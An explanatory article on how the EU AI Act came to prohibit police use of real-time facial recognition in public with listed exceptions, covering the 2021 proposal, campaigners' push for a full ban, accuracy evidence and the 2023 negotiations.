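# The fight over real-time facial recognition in the EU AI Act

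## What real-time biometric identification is, and what the Commission proposed in 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. One of its provisions covers whether police may use live facial recognition, in which software compares every face that passes a camera in a street or station with a list of people the police are looking for, so that they can act on a match at once. The EU's institutions fought over that provision from 2021 to 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a prohibition with exceptions. Campaigners and the European Parliament wanted a ban without exceptions, while national governments wanted their police to have leeway to use the technology. The deal of December 2023 prohibited the practice except for listed purposes.

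Remote biometric identification (RBI) means using a system to identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The legal term also covers identification by gait or voice. In real-time RBI, the system captures the data, compares it and produces a result without significant delay.

### One face through a live system

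Suppose police are looking for a man wanted for robbery and set up a camera outside a railway station. Beforehand, they assemble a watchlist, the set of reference images that the system will compare with passers-by. Britain is outside the EU, but its police have documented the procedure in detail. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), guidance for forces in England and Wales, officers create a watchlist for the particular deployment, and it is normally a small part of a much larger image collection. The software turns each watchlist photograph into a template, a mathematical representation of the face's features.

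Now a woman who has nothing to do with the robbery walks out of the station. The camera can capture her face well enough only in its "zone of recognition", the part of its view where light, focus and resolution are good enough. Software finds her face in the frame, but this doesn't identify her. *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, notes that a camera that only detects faces is not necessarily a facial recognition system. Recognition begins when the software extracts a template from her face and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which indicates how likely it is that two images show the same person but never establishes that they do.

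The police or the developer sets a similarity threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. With a low threshold, the system misses fewer people on the watchlist but flags more people who are not on it, which is why the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) warns forces against simply maximising the number of correct hits.

If the woman's score stays below the threshold, she notices nothing, and British systems delete her biometric data immediately, according to the UK Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). If her score is above the threshold, an operator compares the two images and an officer on the street decides whether to approach her. All this has to happen quickly because she is walking away.

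Much of the later argument concerns the passer-by who triggers no alert. To find out that she is not on the list, the system has to measure her face, and it does the same to everyone else leaving the station. The European Data Protection Board considers processing biometric data a serious interference with a person's rights, whatever the result.

Post RBI applies the same matching to recorded images or video. Typically an investigator wants to identify an unknown face from a security camera, whereas in a live operation the police already know whom they want and search the crowd for them. The Commission set the boundary at a "significant delay" without specifying its length. It added that short delays still count as real time, so that police could not avoid the rules by briefly holding back footage. The Commission considered live use more serious because the consequences are immediate, officers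 have little chance to check or correct a match, and a feeling of constant surveillance may keep people away from demonstrations.

Two other technologies are often called facial recognition but are not RBI. One is the face matching that unlocks a phone, which compares one face with one stored template to confirm that a person is who she claims to be. The Commission distinguished this one-to-one matching from the one-to-many matching of RBI in its questions and answers on the proposal, which EACCNY, a chamber of commerce, reposted as *New rules for Artificial Intelligence*. The other is biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as age, sex, ethnic origin or political orientation and need not involve a name.

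### How the EU makes a law, and where this one put police cameras

The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot adopt them. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which consists of the governments of the 27 member states, each amend the draft separately. A committee of the states' ambassadors, Coreper, prepares the Council's positions and decides how much its negotiators may concede. Once both sides have a position (the Council's is called its "general approach"), they meet with the Commission in closed negotiations, called trilogues, to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must then each approve. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council agreed its general approach on 6 December 2022, and Parliament agreed its position on 14 June 2023, the day of the first trilogue, according to the Council of the European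 Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a briefing note for the ambassadors.

The proposal resembled product safety law, with duties that grow with the risk of a use. Most AI systems carry minimal risk and face no new duties. People using limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems, for example in recruitment, education or policing, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before they go on sale. The strictest tier is a list of prohibited practices, which had four entries in 2021: harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of real-time RBI in public. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists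 nine. The newest prohibition, which applies from December 2026, covers AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material.

From the beginning, the ban on police use of real-time biometric identification was the only prohibition with exceptions. Gross's *AI Act proposal* (2021), the slides that the Commission official Kilian Gross used to brief national delegates that September, lists it fourth, after three absolute prohibitions.

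### The text of 21 April 2021

Article 5(1)(d), which became Article 5(1)(h) in the final law, prohibited the use of real-time RBI systems "in publicly accessible spaces for the purpose of law enforcement". *Facial Recognition* (2021), from a research chair in Grenoble, reproduces the provision with the related definitions and preamble. Gross explained that the ban applied only if a use met five conditions: it had to be for law enforcement, involve identification rather than verification, and take place at a distance, in real time and in a publicly accessible space. Such a space is any physical place, publicly or privately owned, that an undetermined number of people may enter, such as a street, station or shop, even if they need a ticket. Homes, offices and factories normally do not count, and neither does the internet. Gross's example of a plainly prohibited use was a town square where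 cameras capture every face and check it live against a police database.

The police could nevertheless use such a system where it was "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

- the targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat, either to people's lives or physical safety or of a terrorist attack;
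- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting a perpetrator or suspect of an offence in one of the 32 categories of the European Arrest Warrant, the EU's fast-track system for handing suspects over between member states, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

The third exception is by far the widest. The 32 categories include murder, rape and terrorism, but also fraud, swindling, product piracy, trafficking in cultural goods and helping people to enter or stay in a country without authorisation. The three-year test narrows the list less than it seems to, because it depends on the maximum sentence the law allows, not the sentence a court is likely to pass. The Commission conceded in the preamble that live identification would be far easier to justify for some of the offences than for others, yet it kept them all. It made clear in another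 set of slides, *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, that it had borrowed only the list, so no arrest warrant had to have been issued. In the same slides, it interpreted the other two exceptions broadly. A search for victims could include missing persons where the police cannot rule out a crime, and a threat to life could include a vulnerable missing person who urgently needs medication.

The Commission used more dramatic cases to explain the exceptions. Gross gave the examples of a kidnapped child, credible signs of an attack on a football match, and a murderer reportedly on the train from Madrid to Barcelona. In the last case, police would switch on the system at the station for a limited time. Few people would object to any of these uses, but the exceptions as worded covered much more.

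Even when an exception applied, Article 5(3) required police to submit a reasoned request for each use to a judge or an independent administrative authority before using the system. The judge or authority could approve the request only if satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use was necessary and proportionate. Article 5(2) required consideration of how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and how the system would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Each use also needed limits on time, place and the persons sought. In a justified emergency, police could start using the system first and request authorisation during the operation or afterwards. The article set no deadline for this late request, though the preamble called for it to be made as soon as possible. The article also did not specify what should happen to the results if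 the judge or authority refused.

Another condition, in Article 5(4), may have been the most important politically. It let each member state decide whether to allow real-time RBI fully, partly or not at all. A state that wanted it had to adopt detailed national rules stating which purposes and offences they covered. An EU regulation normally applies directly in every country, and the prohibition would have done so. But Gross told the delegates that the exceptions would have no effect until a state wrote them into its own law, so the ban would have been complete in any country that passed no such law.

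*Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (European Law Blog, 2021) describes a workshop held five days after the proposal, where Commission officials, police, regulators and campaigners discussed whether to ban real-time biometric identification everywhere. Participants pointed out that police in several states considered the technology useful, and that member states had never given the EU their powers over national security, public order or identity checks. The post concludes that the Commission was trying to "nationalise" the debate over a ban by moving it from Brussels to the national capitals. It adds that the draft failed to define "national law", so in some countries a government decree might have been enough to permit the practice without a vote in parliament.

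Some at the workshop doubted that the prohibition changed much, because the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, already permits biometric processing only where it is strictly necessary. The European Law Blog answered that the draft ruled out certain uses entirely, such as identifying the participants in a protest, and created a new authorisation procedure. The new procedure is the stronger point, because a regulator could already have objected that scanning a protest was not strictly necessary, but EU law did not oblige the police to ask a judge beforehand.

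### What the prohibition left out

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, defended the ban at its launch by saying that there is "no room for mass surveillance in European society" (The Portugal News, 2021). The ban was much narrower than that statement suggests. It did not cover live scanning of crowds for purposes other than law enforcement, or any scanning of recorded footage.

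Police could therefore go on using post RBI. Gross cited the analysis of footage after the G20 summit in Hamburg as an example of something the ban did not cover. The French code of criminal procedure already provided a basis for the practice, and a man identified that way after a burglary in Lyon had unsuccessfully challenged it in court in 2019. The AI Act also would not stop shops from scanning customers for known shoplifters, or a town hall from using live recognition to speed up entry to a venue. The Danish football club Brøndby had been scanning fans outside its stadium since July 2019 to pick out those it had banned.

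These uses still fell into the high-risk tier. The systems had to log each period of use and the database they searched, and at least two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The Commission told the public that biometric identification systems would always need a third-party assessment, but under Article 43(1) of its proposal, a provider that fully applied the EU's technical standards could assess its own system.

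For private users, the Commission relied on existing law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public bodies, prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless one of a closed list of grounds applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The European Commission described this as "a prohibition with exceptions", which is also what it was proposing for the police. The GDPR does not apply to police work, and the directive that does is worded as a permission under strict conditions. The Commission saw this as a gap and proposed new rules for the police. Its president, von der Leyen (2021), wrote to Patrick Breyer, a member of Parliament who had complained about the plans, that the aim was to complement data protection law, not to replace or weaken it.

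The GDPR's limits on private facial recognition depend on who applies them. In February 2020 a French court ruled that using the technology at the gates of two high schools was unlawful, because the pupils' consent was not valid and less intrusive means were available. But the Danish data protection authority approved Brøndby's system with safeguards such as keeping it off the internet.

The draft banned only the use of real-time RBI, whereas it banned both sale and use for the other three prohibited practices. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the final law kept this limit. A European company could go on developing live systems and, once the systems had passed the high-risk checks, sell them to police forces in the EU. Even a ban on sale would not have stopped a company from supplying police forces outside the EU, because the Act defines placing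 a system on the market as supplying it on the Union market.

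## The campaign for a full ban, and the case for police exceptions

Twelve civil society groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign in November 2020, as EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020) reported. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, was at its centre. The groups wanted the EU to outlaw "biometric mass surveillance", their term for untargeted or arbitrarily targeted biometric monitoring of people in public. This was a much wider ban than the one the Commission proposed in April 2021.

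### The petition

The campaign had two phases, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). First, national groups investigated and challenged local uses of the technology. From February 2021, the coalition collected signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition asking the Commission to propose a law. An initiative needs a million signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven countries. If it succeeds, the Commission must meet the organisers and reply formally, but it does not have to propose a law.

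The European Commission registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. EDRi took this as recognition that the EU had the power to ban the practice, which many politicians and analysts had denied. Registration is weak evidence of that power, since the Commission refuses registration on this ground only if a request is manifestly outside its powers.

The demands in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* went well beyond the Commission's later draft, covering companies as well as police, and development and trials as well as use. The organisers argued that existing data protection law had such broad exceptions that courts and regulators had to strike down systems one at a time. One weakness was that their wording targeted indiscriminate or arbitrary use, but a judge-approved search for one named fugitive is neither indiscriminate nor obviously arbitrary. The initiative's annex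 addresses this by treating all biometric identification in public spaces as inherently disproportionate, the very point that supporters of the exceptions disputed.

The petition failed even though the Commission had extended its deadline to August 2022 because of the pandemic. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final count as 78,092 signatures, less than 8% of the target. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) blames the campaign's refusal to buy targeted advertising, which it says all six successful initiatives had used. The campaign also had very little money. The organisers declared about €47,000, nearly all of it from EDRi. EU rules also required signatories to give either their address and date of birth or a national identity number, which was awkward for a privacy campaign to request.

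### Allies, and what the campaign can take credit for

The coalition did better at recruiting organisations, growing to 76, including a football supporters' association, a trade union federation and a group defending the rights of Roma and Sinti. It gained more powerful allies in June 2021, when the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the draft AI Act, announced in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021). They called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", which would have covered private operators as well.

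Parliament followed in October with a non-binding resolution on AI in policing, passed by 377 votes to 248 with 62 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, 2021). *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) reported that the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, voted against it with seven exceptions, while the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens voted for it without exception.

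The campaign called the vote a huge victory, but the European Parliament's text stopped short of a full ban. It asked for a permanent ban on recognising people in public by features such as gait and voice, but only a moratorium on police identification by face. The moratorium would exempt the identification of crime victims and last until the technology was unbiased, the legal safeguards were strict and there was evidence that it was necessary. A separate paragraph called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance" in public, so an MEP who thought a court-approved search was not mass surveillance could have voted for the whole text.

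The best evidence of the campaign's influence comes from national cases. One member group, Homo Digitalis, complained to the Greek data protection authority about Clearview AI, a company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet for face searches, and the authority fined the company €20 million. The Italian authority fined it the same amount after complaints that came partly from the coalition. After the local Chaos Computer Club complained, the city of Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would detect suspicious behaviour. The Clearview cases also slightly support opponents of a full ban, because regulators won them under existing law.

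The claims about Brussels are weaker. Reclaim Your Face says it "managed to include" the ban in the Commission's draft and lists the joint opinion among its successes. The order of events fits the first claim but doesn't establish it. The second is doubtful because the initiative's own annex, written before the opinion, quotes the Data Protection Supervisor already calling for a halt to automated recognition in almost the same words the opinion later used. The campaigners probably did more by keeping the subject in front of members of Parliament. Both lead negotiators on the AI Act had publicly backed a ban by May 2022, after meetings with the campaign and an open letter from 53 organisations.

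### Scanning everyone to find one person

The first argument for a ban is that live facial recognition checks everyone who passes, including people who are not on the watchlist, whereas police normally need some reason to suspect a person before checking their identity. In its 2021 resolution, Parliament argued that criminal law responds to offences and does not assume that everyone is dangerous and needs watching. The citizens' initiative described the practice as turning all people into potential suspects.

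Supporters reply that the intrusion is tiny, because the software doesn't determine the woman's name and police delete her data within moments if there is no match. In a trial in Western Australia, police pixelated the faces of people who were not on the list. Supporters also argue that an officer standing at the station exit with a photograph looks at everyone too, and that nobody considers this mass surveillance.

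The comparison with the officer works for one exit and one photograph, but less well for a watchlist of thousands and cameras that scan millions of people. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, or about 3,500 faces for each arrest, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Whether this is proportionate depends on the reason for the arrest, and watchlists can include people police do not want to arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objected that most of the people the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest. A rule restricted to kidnappings and murders would avoid much of that criticism, but not the basic objection to checking people without suspicion.

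### Protest and anonymity

The two data protection bodies said that live recognition "means the end of anonymity" in public places. They worried more about how people behave when any camera might identify them than about individual matches. The Commission had acknowledged the same risk for demonstrations.

The European Court of Human Rights took up this argument in *Glukhin v. Russia* in July 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated. It is not an EU court, but its rulings bind all EU countries in cases against them. In August 2019, Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found photographs of him on Telegram, identified him in less than two days, and arrested him in the underground a week after his protest. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had found him. A Russian court fined him about €283 for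 failing to give notice of a demonstration.

Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology, so he could not prove they had used it. The judges accepted his account because the government offered no other explanation and had implicitly acknowledged using live recognition. They found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. They held that live facial recognition requires "the highest level of justification" and said that using it against peaceful protesters could deter others.

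Campaigners could fairly cite this ruling as support, but the judges did not endorse a ban. They expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general, and accepted that fighting terrorism and organised crime depends heavily on modern identification techniques. Cocito's paper *Glukhin v. Russia* (2024) reads the ruling as treating the technology as highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. The judges found that Russian law had no limits on the purposes or targets of facial recognition, no authorisation procedure and no supervision. The Commission's draft had at least the limits and an authorisation procedure.

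Supporters of the exceptions can therefore fairly reply that, under the draft, no judge could have approved a search for a man with a cardboard figure. But whether cameras deter people from protesting depends on what people believe, and a demonstrator looking at a camera cannot tell whether it is only recording, being used to search for a murderer or being used to search for her. Campaigners also assert this effect more confidently than the evidence supports. The Strasbourg judges wrote that it "could" happen but did not measure it.

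### False alarms

Errors were the most concrete part of the campaigners' case, and here the evidence has changed most. Parliament warned in 2021 that even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, five of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 80% of those five. That gives four correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces about 100 false ones:

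- correct alerts: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- false alerts: 99,995 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- chance that an alert is correct: 4 ÷ 104 ≈ 4%

If a system wrongly flagged 0.1% of 100,000 innocent passers-by, it would produce about 100 false alerts. If it also correctly flagged four people the police were looking for, 25 out of 26 alerts would be wrong, because innocent people are so much more numerous. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about ten false alerts, and 29% of alerts would be correct.

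The first of these rates is close to the one the German government reported from a test in Berlin. From August 2017 to July 2018, federal police tested three systems at Südkreuz station. About 300 volunteers supplied photographs and carried transponders, so the testers knew when a volunteer passed and could count the misses. The interior ministry reported a detection rate above 80% and a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and called the test a success.

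The Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten early trials in London between 2016 and 2019, using real watchlists and crowds. Researchers from the University of Essex observed six of them. In those six, the system raised 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, of whom eight were the right person and 14 were not. The researchers counted eight verified matches out of 42 alerts, while the Met divided its errors by all the faces scanned and reported an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations can be correct, and people still quote the one that supports their position.

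Recent deployments have produced far fewer false alarms. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) give the main figures from the Met's latest annual report, which covers September 2024 to September 2025. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describe the force's next step, a six-month test of cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that British Transport Police tried the technology at railway stations. The Australian figures, from 100 deployments at 43 locations, come from Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026).

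| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | about 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Australia, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 |

At London's false-alert rate of about 0.0003%, scanning the 100,000 people in the invented example would produce a false alert only about one time in three, so Parliament's warning no longer describes such a deployment. False alerts can still outnumber correct ones where few wanted people pass the cameras. The rail trial had produced one false alert and no correct ones by June 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

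These figures leave out the people the system missed. The College of Policing says police can measure misses only by putting known people, such as officers, on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras, as with the Berlin volunteers. Without such a test, a low number of false alerts may just reflect a high threshold.

The totals also don't show whether errors affect ethnic groups equally. Eight of the ten people whom London's system wrongly flagged were Black. The Metropolitan Police said the imbalance was not statistically significant because the sample was so small. Whether it was significant depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If half were Black and false alerts fell at random, eight or more of the ten would be Black about once in 18 times. If 40% were Black, it would happen about once in 80. Any imbalance also depends on how close a match the software requires before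 it issues an alert. The Met and South Wales Police tested their software with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In 2023 the laboratory reported no significant difference between ethnic groups at stricter settings, but more false alarms for Black people at looser ones.

A false alert is also less harmful than a wrongful arrest. Western Australia's police commissioner said police had questioned all nine people and arrested none. Civil Liberties Australia proposed measuring error by how many of the 122 arrested people are not convicted, but a court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly.

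### The case for exceptions

Supporters of police use could argue for allowing it in emergencies without defending daily scanning of every street. For example, a child may be missing, and police may have her photograph and reason to think her abductor is taking her through a particular station. Officers cannot watch every exit, but the software can monitor them all, and it would only briefly compare other travellers' faces with her photograph. If a judge agrees that nothing else is likely to work in time, an absolute ban protects those travellers from very little and may lead to the child's death.

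The EPP made this argument in June 2023, when it tried to restore the Commission's exceptions before Parliament's vote. Geoffroy Didier, a French member, accused the other groups of putting ideology before safety, and his Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's text balanced and its exceptions targeted, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. Ylva Johansson, the EU's home affairs commissioner, had told Parliament in 2021 that it did not have to choose between protecting rights and protecting lives. She cited the quick capture of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries as an example of digital technology generally, not of live facial recognition.

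The three exceptions vary in strength. Live recognition can help prevent an attack only if police already know who the attacker is and have a usable picture. Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian Socialist who wrote the 2021 resolution, also argued that people who want to hide will find a way. The search for a missing child is the most persuasive case morally, but there is little evidence for it in recent figures. The closest example is the ten people whom Western Australian police located for welfare checks.

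The evidence that the technology helps police catch fugitives is much better. More than a quarter of London's 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. By October 2025 the Met had made over 1,400 arrests with the technology, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail unless officers may use technology to keep pace with criminals. If police gave up the tool, some suspects like these would stay free for longer.

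Nobody knows how many arrests depended on the cameras, because police would have caught some of the suspects by other means. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also credits the Croydon cameras with a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the same period a year earlier. Without a similar area for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the cameras contributed. The rail trial, which cost about £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests, shows how much the benefit depends on the place and the watchlist.

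The requirement for a judge's approval was meant to make the police exceptions acceptable. It is a real constraint, and close to what the European Court of Human Rights found missing in Russia. But the judge normally hears only from the police, and nobody represents the thousands of people whose faces the system will scan.

### Whether exceptions stay narrow

Campaigners also had an objection that applies even if every exception is reasonable. An emergency search needs cameras, software and trained operators to be in place beforehand. Once a city has paid for them, it can use them for something else with little more than a different watchlist, and there will always be another serious crime to justify doing so. Amnesty International (2023) took the strictest position, arguing that no technical or legal fix can make RBI compatible with human rights and that an outright ban is the only safeguard.

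In the most extreme example, Moscow had equipped about 3,000 cameras with live recognition by September 2017 and all of its roughly 175,000 cameras three years later, according to the Strasbourg judgment. Britain has moved in the same direction more slowly. Police there held their first trials in 2016 and 2017 and later scanned 4.7 million faces in a single year, Liberty Investigates reported in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. The Met followed its Croydon pilot with plans for cameras in the West End and Soho. British Transport Police extended its trial to Underground stations in August 2026, as it announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, although the trial had produced almost nothing at earlier stations. The Home Office has also tested the technology for immigration enforcement at the port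 of Holyhead, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*.

This is good evidence that use spreads when the law does little to stop it. It is weaker evidence for Amnesty's claim that no safeguard can work, because neither country had a statute like the one the Commission proposed, which limited use to a closed list of purposes and required a judge's approval each time. A later government could widen that list or repeal a full ban, but after a ban it would first have to buy the equipment, and until then no police unit could cite arrests made with it.

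### If the system never made a mistake

Perfectly accurate software would eliminate false alarms and unequal error rates, but it would not fix unequal watchlists. If police list more people from one community, they would still stop more people from that community. Checking everyone to find one person would be just as indiscriminate, though easier to justify, since every alert would be correct and the system would miss no one on the list. People would have more reason to fear attending a protest, because the system could identify everyone there. Limiting the system to emergencies would also be harder if it always worked.

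The people asking for restrictions in 2021 wanted different things. Better software and strict safeguards could in principle have ended Parliament's conditional moratorium on facial identification, but better software would have done very little to satisfy the data protection authorities and Amnesty.

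## How Parliament's ban became a prohibition with exceptions

Governments in the Council were widening the exceptions while campaigners were still collecting signatures for a broader ban. They worked from drafts by the Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months. A November 2021 redraft, quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch, would have let police use real-time RBI against threats to critical infrastructure and health, as well as to life and physical safety.

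### What the governments wanted

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and went further. According to Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence*, which draws on the news site Euractiv, France wanted to drop the requirement that a threat be "imminent". It also wanted to let police search for suspects in any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years, even if the offence was not among the 32 categories in the Commission's draft.

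The word "imminent" limits how long police can scan. If they learn that someone plans to attack a football match on Saturday, they can scan the crowd on Saturday. Without that word, they could ask to start as soon as they knew of a specific and serious plot, even if the attack was months away.

Police forces lobbied for such changes. European police chiefs publicly called for exemptions in May 2022, and an informal group of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, pressed governments in private. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes an internal document that credits the group's lobbying with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics. The document may exaggerate the group's influence, since several governments wanted the same changes anyway.

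The ambassadors settled the Council's position on 18 November 2022, and ministers unanimously adopted it as the general approach on 6 December. This text dropped "imminent", kept critical infrastructure and health, and added other specific offences carrying at least five years to the 32 categories. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, it also let authorities use the technology to identify someone who would not or could not prove their identity during a check. Prisons and border control areas would not count as publicly accessible spaces, the article adds, so the prohibition would not apply there.

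The vote was unanimous, although Germany and Austria had openly objected to such wide police use, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023).

### Parliament votes for a ban

Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. They negotiated with all seven political groups for about a year and a half, and the responsible committees approved the resulting deal on 11 May 2023. The deal banned anyone from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for any purpose. It also banned post RBI, except where police were investigating a serious crime and had a court's permission.

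The exception for recorded footage was a concession to the EPP. The committees had rejected the group's separate amendment to allow real-time use, and the other groups assumed the matter was closed. But in the week before the full Parliament voted, the EPP tabled new amendments to allow real-time RBI in three cases that broadly matched the Commission's exceptions. Benifei accused the EPP of breaking a pact.

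The amendments failed on 14 June. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* reports a vote of 335 to 235 for keeping the ban. Members also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP passage for the preamble which said that the benefits of real-time use, especially for children's safety, could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. EDRi reported majorities of between 38 and 94 votes on the separate biometric votes, which does not match the 100-vote majority for keeping the ban. Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

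The 499 votes for the final text overstate support for the ban. Benifei said that a very large majority of the EPP had voted for the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, so many of the 499 wanted exceptions. Parliament's negotiators went into the talks with a clear mandate but knew that the largest group would accept something close to the Commission's draft.

Parliament's ban did not cover automated behavioural surveillance, in which software looks for suspicious conduct without identifying anyone. Members voted 306 to 277, with 38 abstentions, against a proposal to prohibit it, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023).

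### The offer of October 2023

By autumn the negotiators had settled many of the easier parts of the law. The day before the 24 October trilogue, Tudorache told Euronews (2023) that the first of three major obstacles was the set of exemptions the Council wanted for law enforcement and national security.

Spain now held the presidency, and it had sketched a compromise in its briefing note to the ambassadors of 17 October. Parliament would accept exceptions for real-time RBI and give up or narrow several of its other new bans. In return, the governments would accept narrower exceptions than either they or the Commission had proposed:

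- Police could search only for victims of abduction, human trafficking, or the sexual exploitation of women and children.
- A threat to life or physical safety would have to be imminent again, and infrastructure would count only if serious disruption, for example to water or energy supplies, harmed a large number of people.
- The list of offences would shrink from 32 to 16.

The presidency also suggested extra safeguards. One would require a judge's decision, where the Commission would have accepted one from an independent administrative authority. Another would require member states to report regularly on matters such as the size of watchlists and the error rate. The presidency described the safeguards as "cumulative or alternative", so it was not promising all of them.

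Parliament would have to give up a lot in exchange. Its ban on emotion recognition, software that is supposed to infer feelings from faces or voices, might no longer cover police and border guards. Police could still sort people by political opinion, religion or sexual orientation if the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. The ban on predicting who will offend would apply only when the authorities restricted someone's rights solely on the basis of a prediction. The governments were already open to banning the untargeted collection of face images from the internet, so accepting that ban would be only a small concession.

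Parliament also gave up its ban on real-time RBI by private operators such as shops and stadiums, a concession that attracted less attention. The presidency noted that Parliament's ban applied to everyone, but discussed it under a heading about law enforcement and proposed a compromise only on police use. The final prohibition covers only law enforcement, so private operators remained subject to data protection law, as the Commission had intended.

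### Both sides move before the last round

Some governments considered even the October offer too strict. Their objections are known mainly from leaked minutes of Coreper meetings, obtained by the journalism network Investigate Europe. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reports that in late November the ambassadors of France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of offences. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. Greece largely succeeded, as the preamble to the final law says that publicly accessible spaces should not include prisons or border control.

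Before the last trilogue, Parliament's negotiators Benifei and Tudorache also made concessions, circulating a counter-proposal that accepted searches for victims of certain serious crimes and for suspects in those crimes, according to Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section*. They had therefore effectively given up the ban without exceptions before the final talks began. Negotiators still had to settle the length of the list of exceptions, the safeguards and the fate of Parliament's other prohibitions.

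### The talks of 6 to 8 December

The final trilogue began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators spent much of the first session on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the exhausted negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning. They stopped after 22 hours without settling the police provisions. Eunews (2023) reported that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position almost in full.

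The German news site netzpolitik.org published the Council's proposed text, headed "final deal", with an article by Maximilian Henning. The text allowed real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) for three purposes and listed 19 offences, each of which had to have a maximum sentence of at least four years. It also let police categorise people by race, politics or religion if there was a direct link to a crime or threat, and required them only to notify the authorities when they used retrospective RBI.

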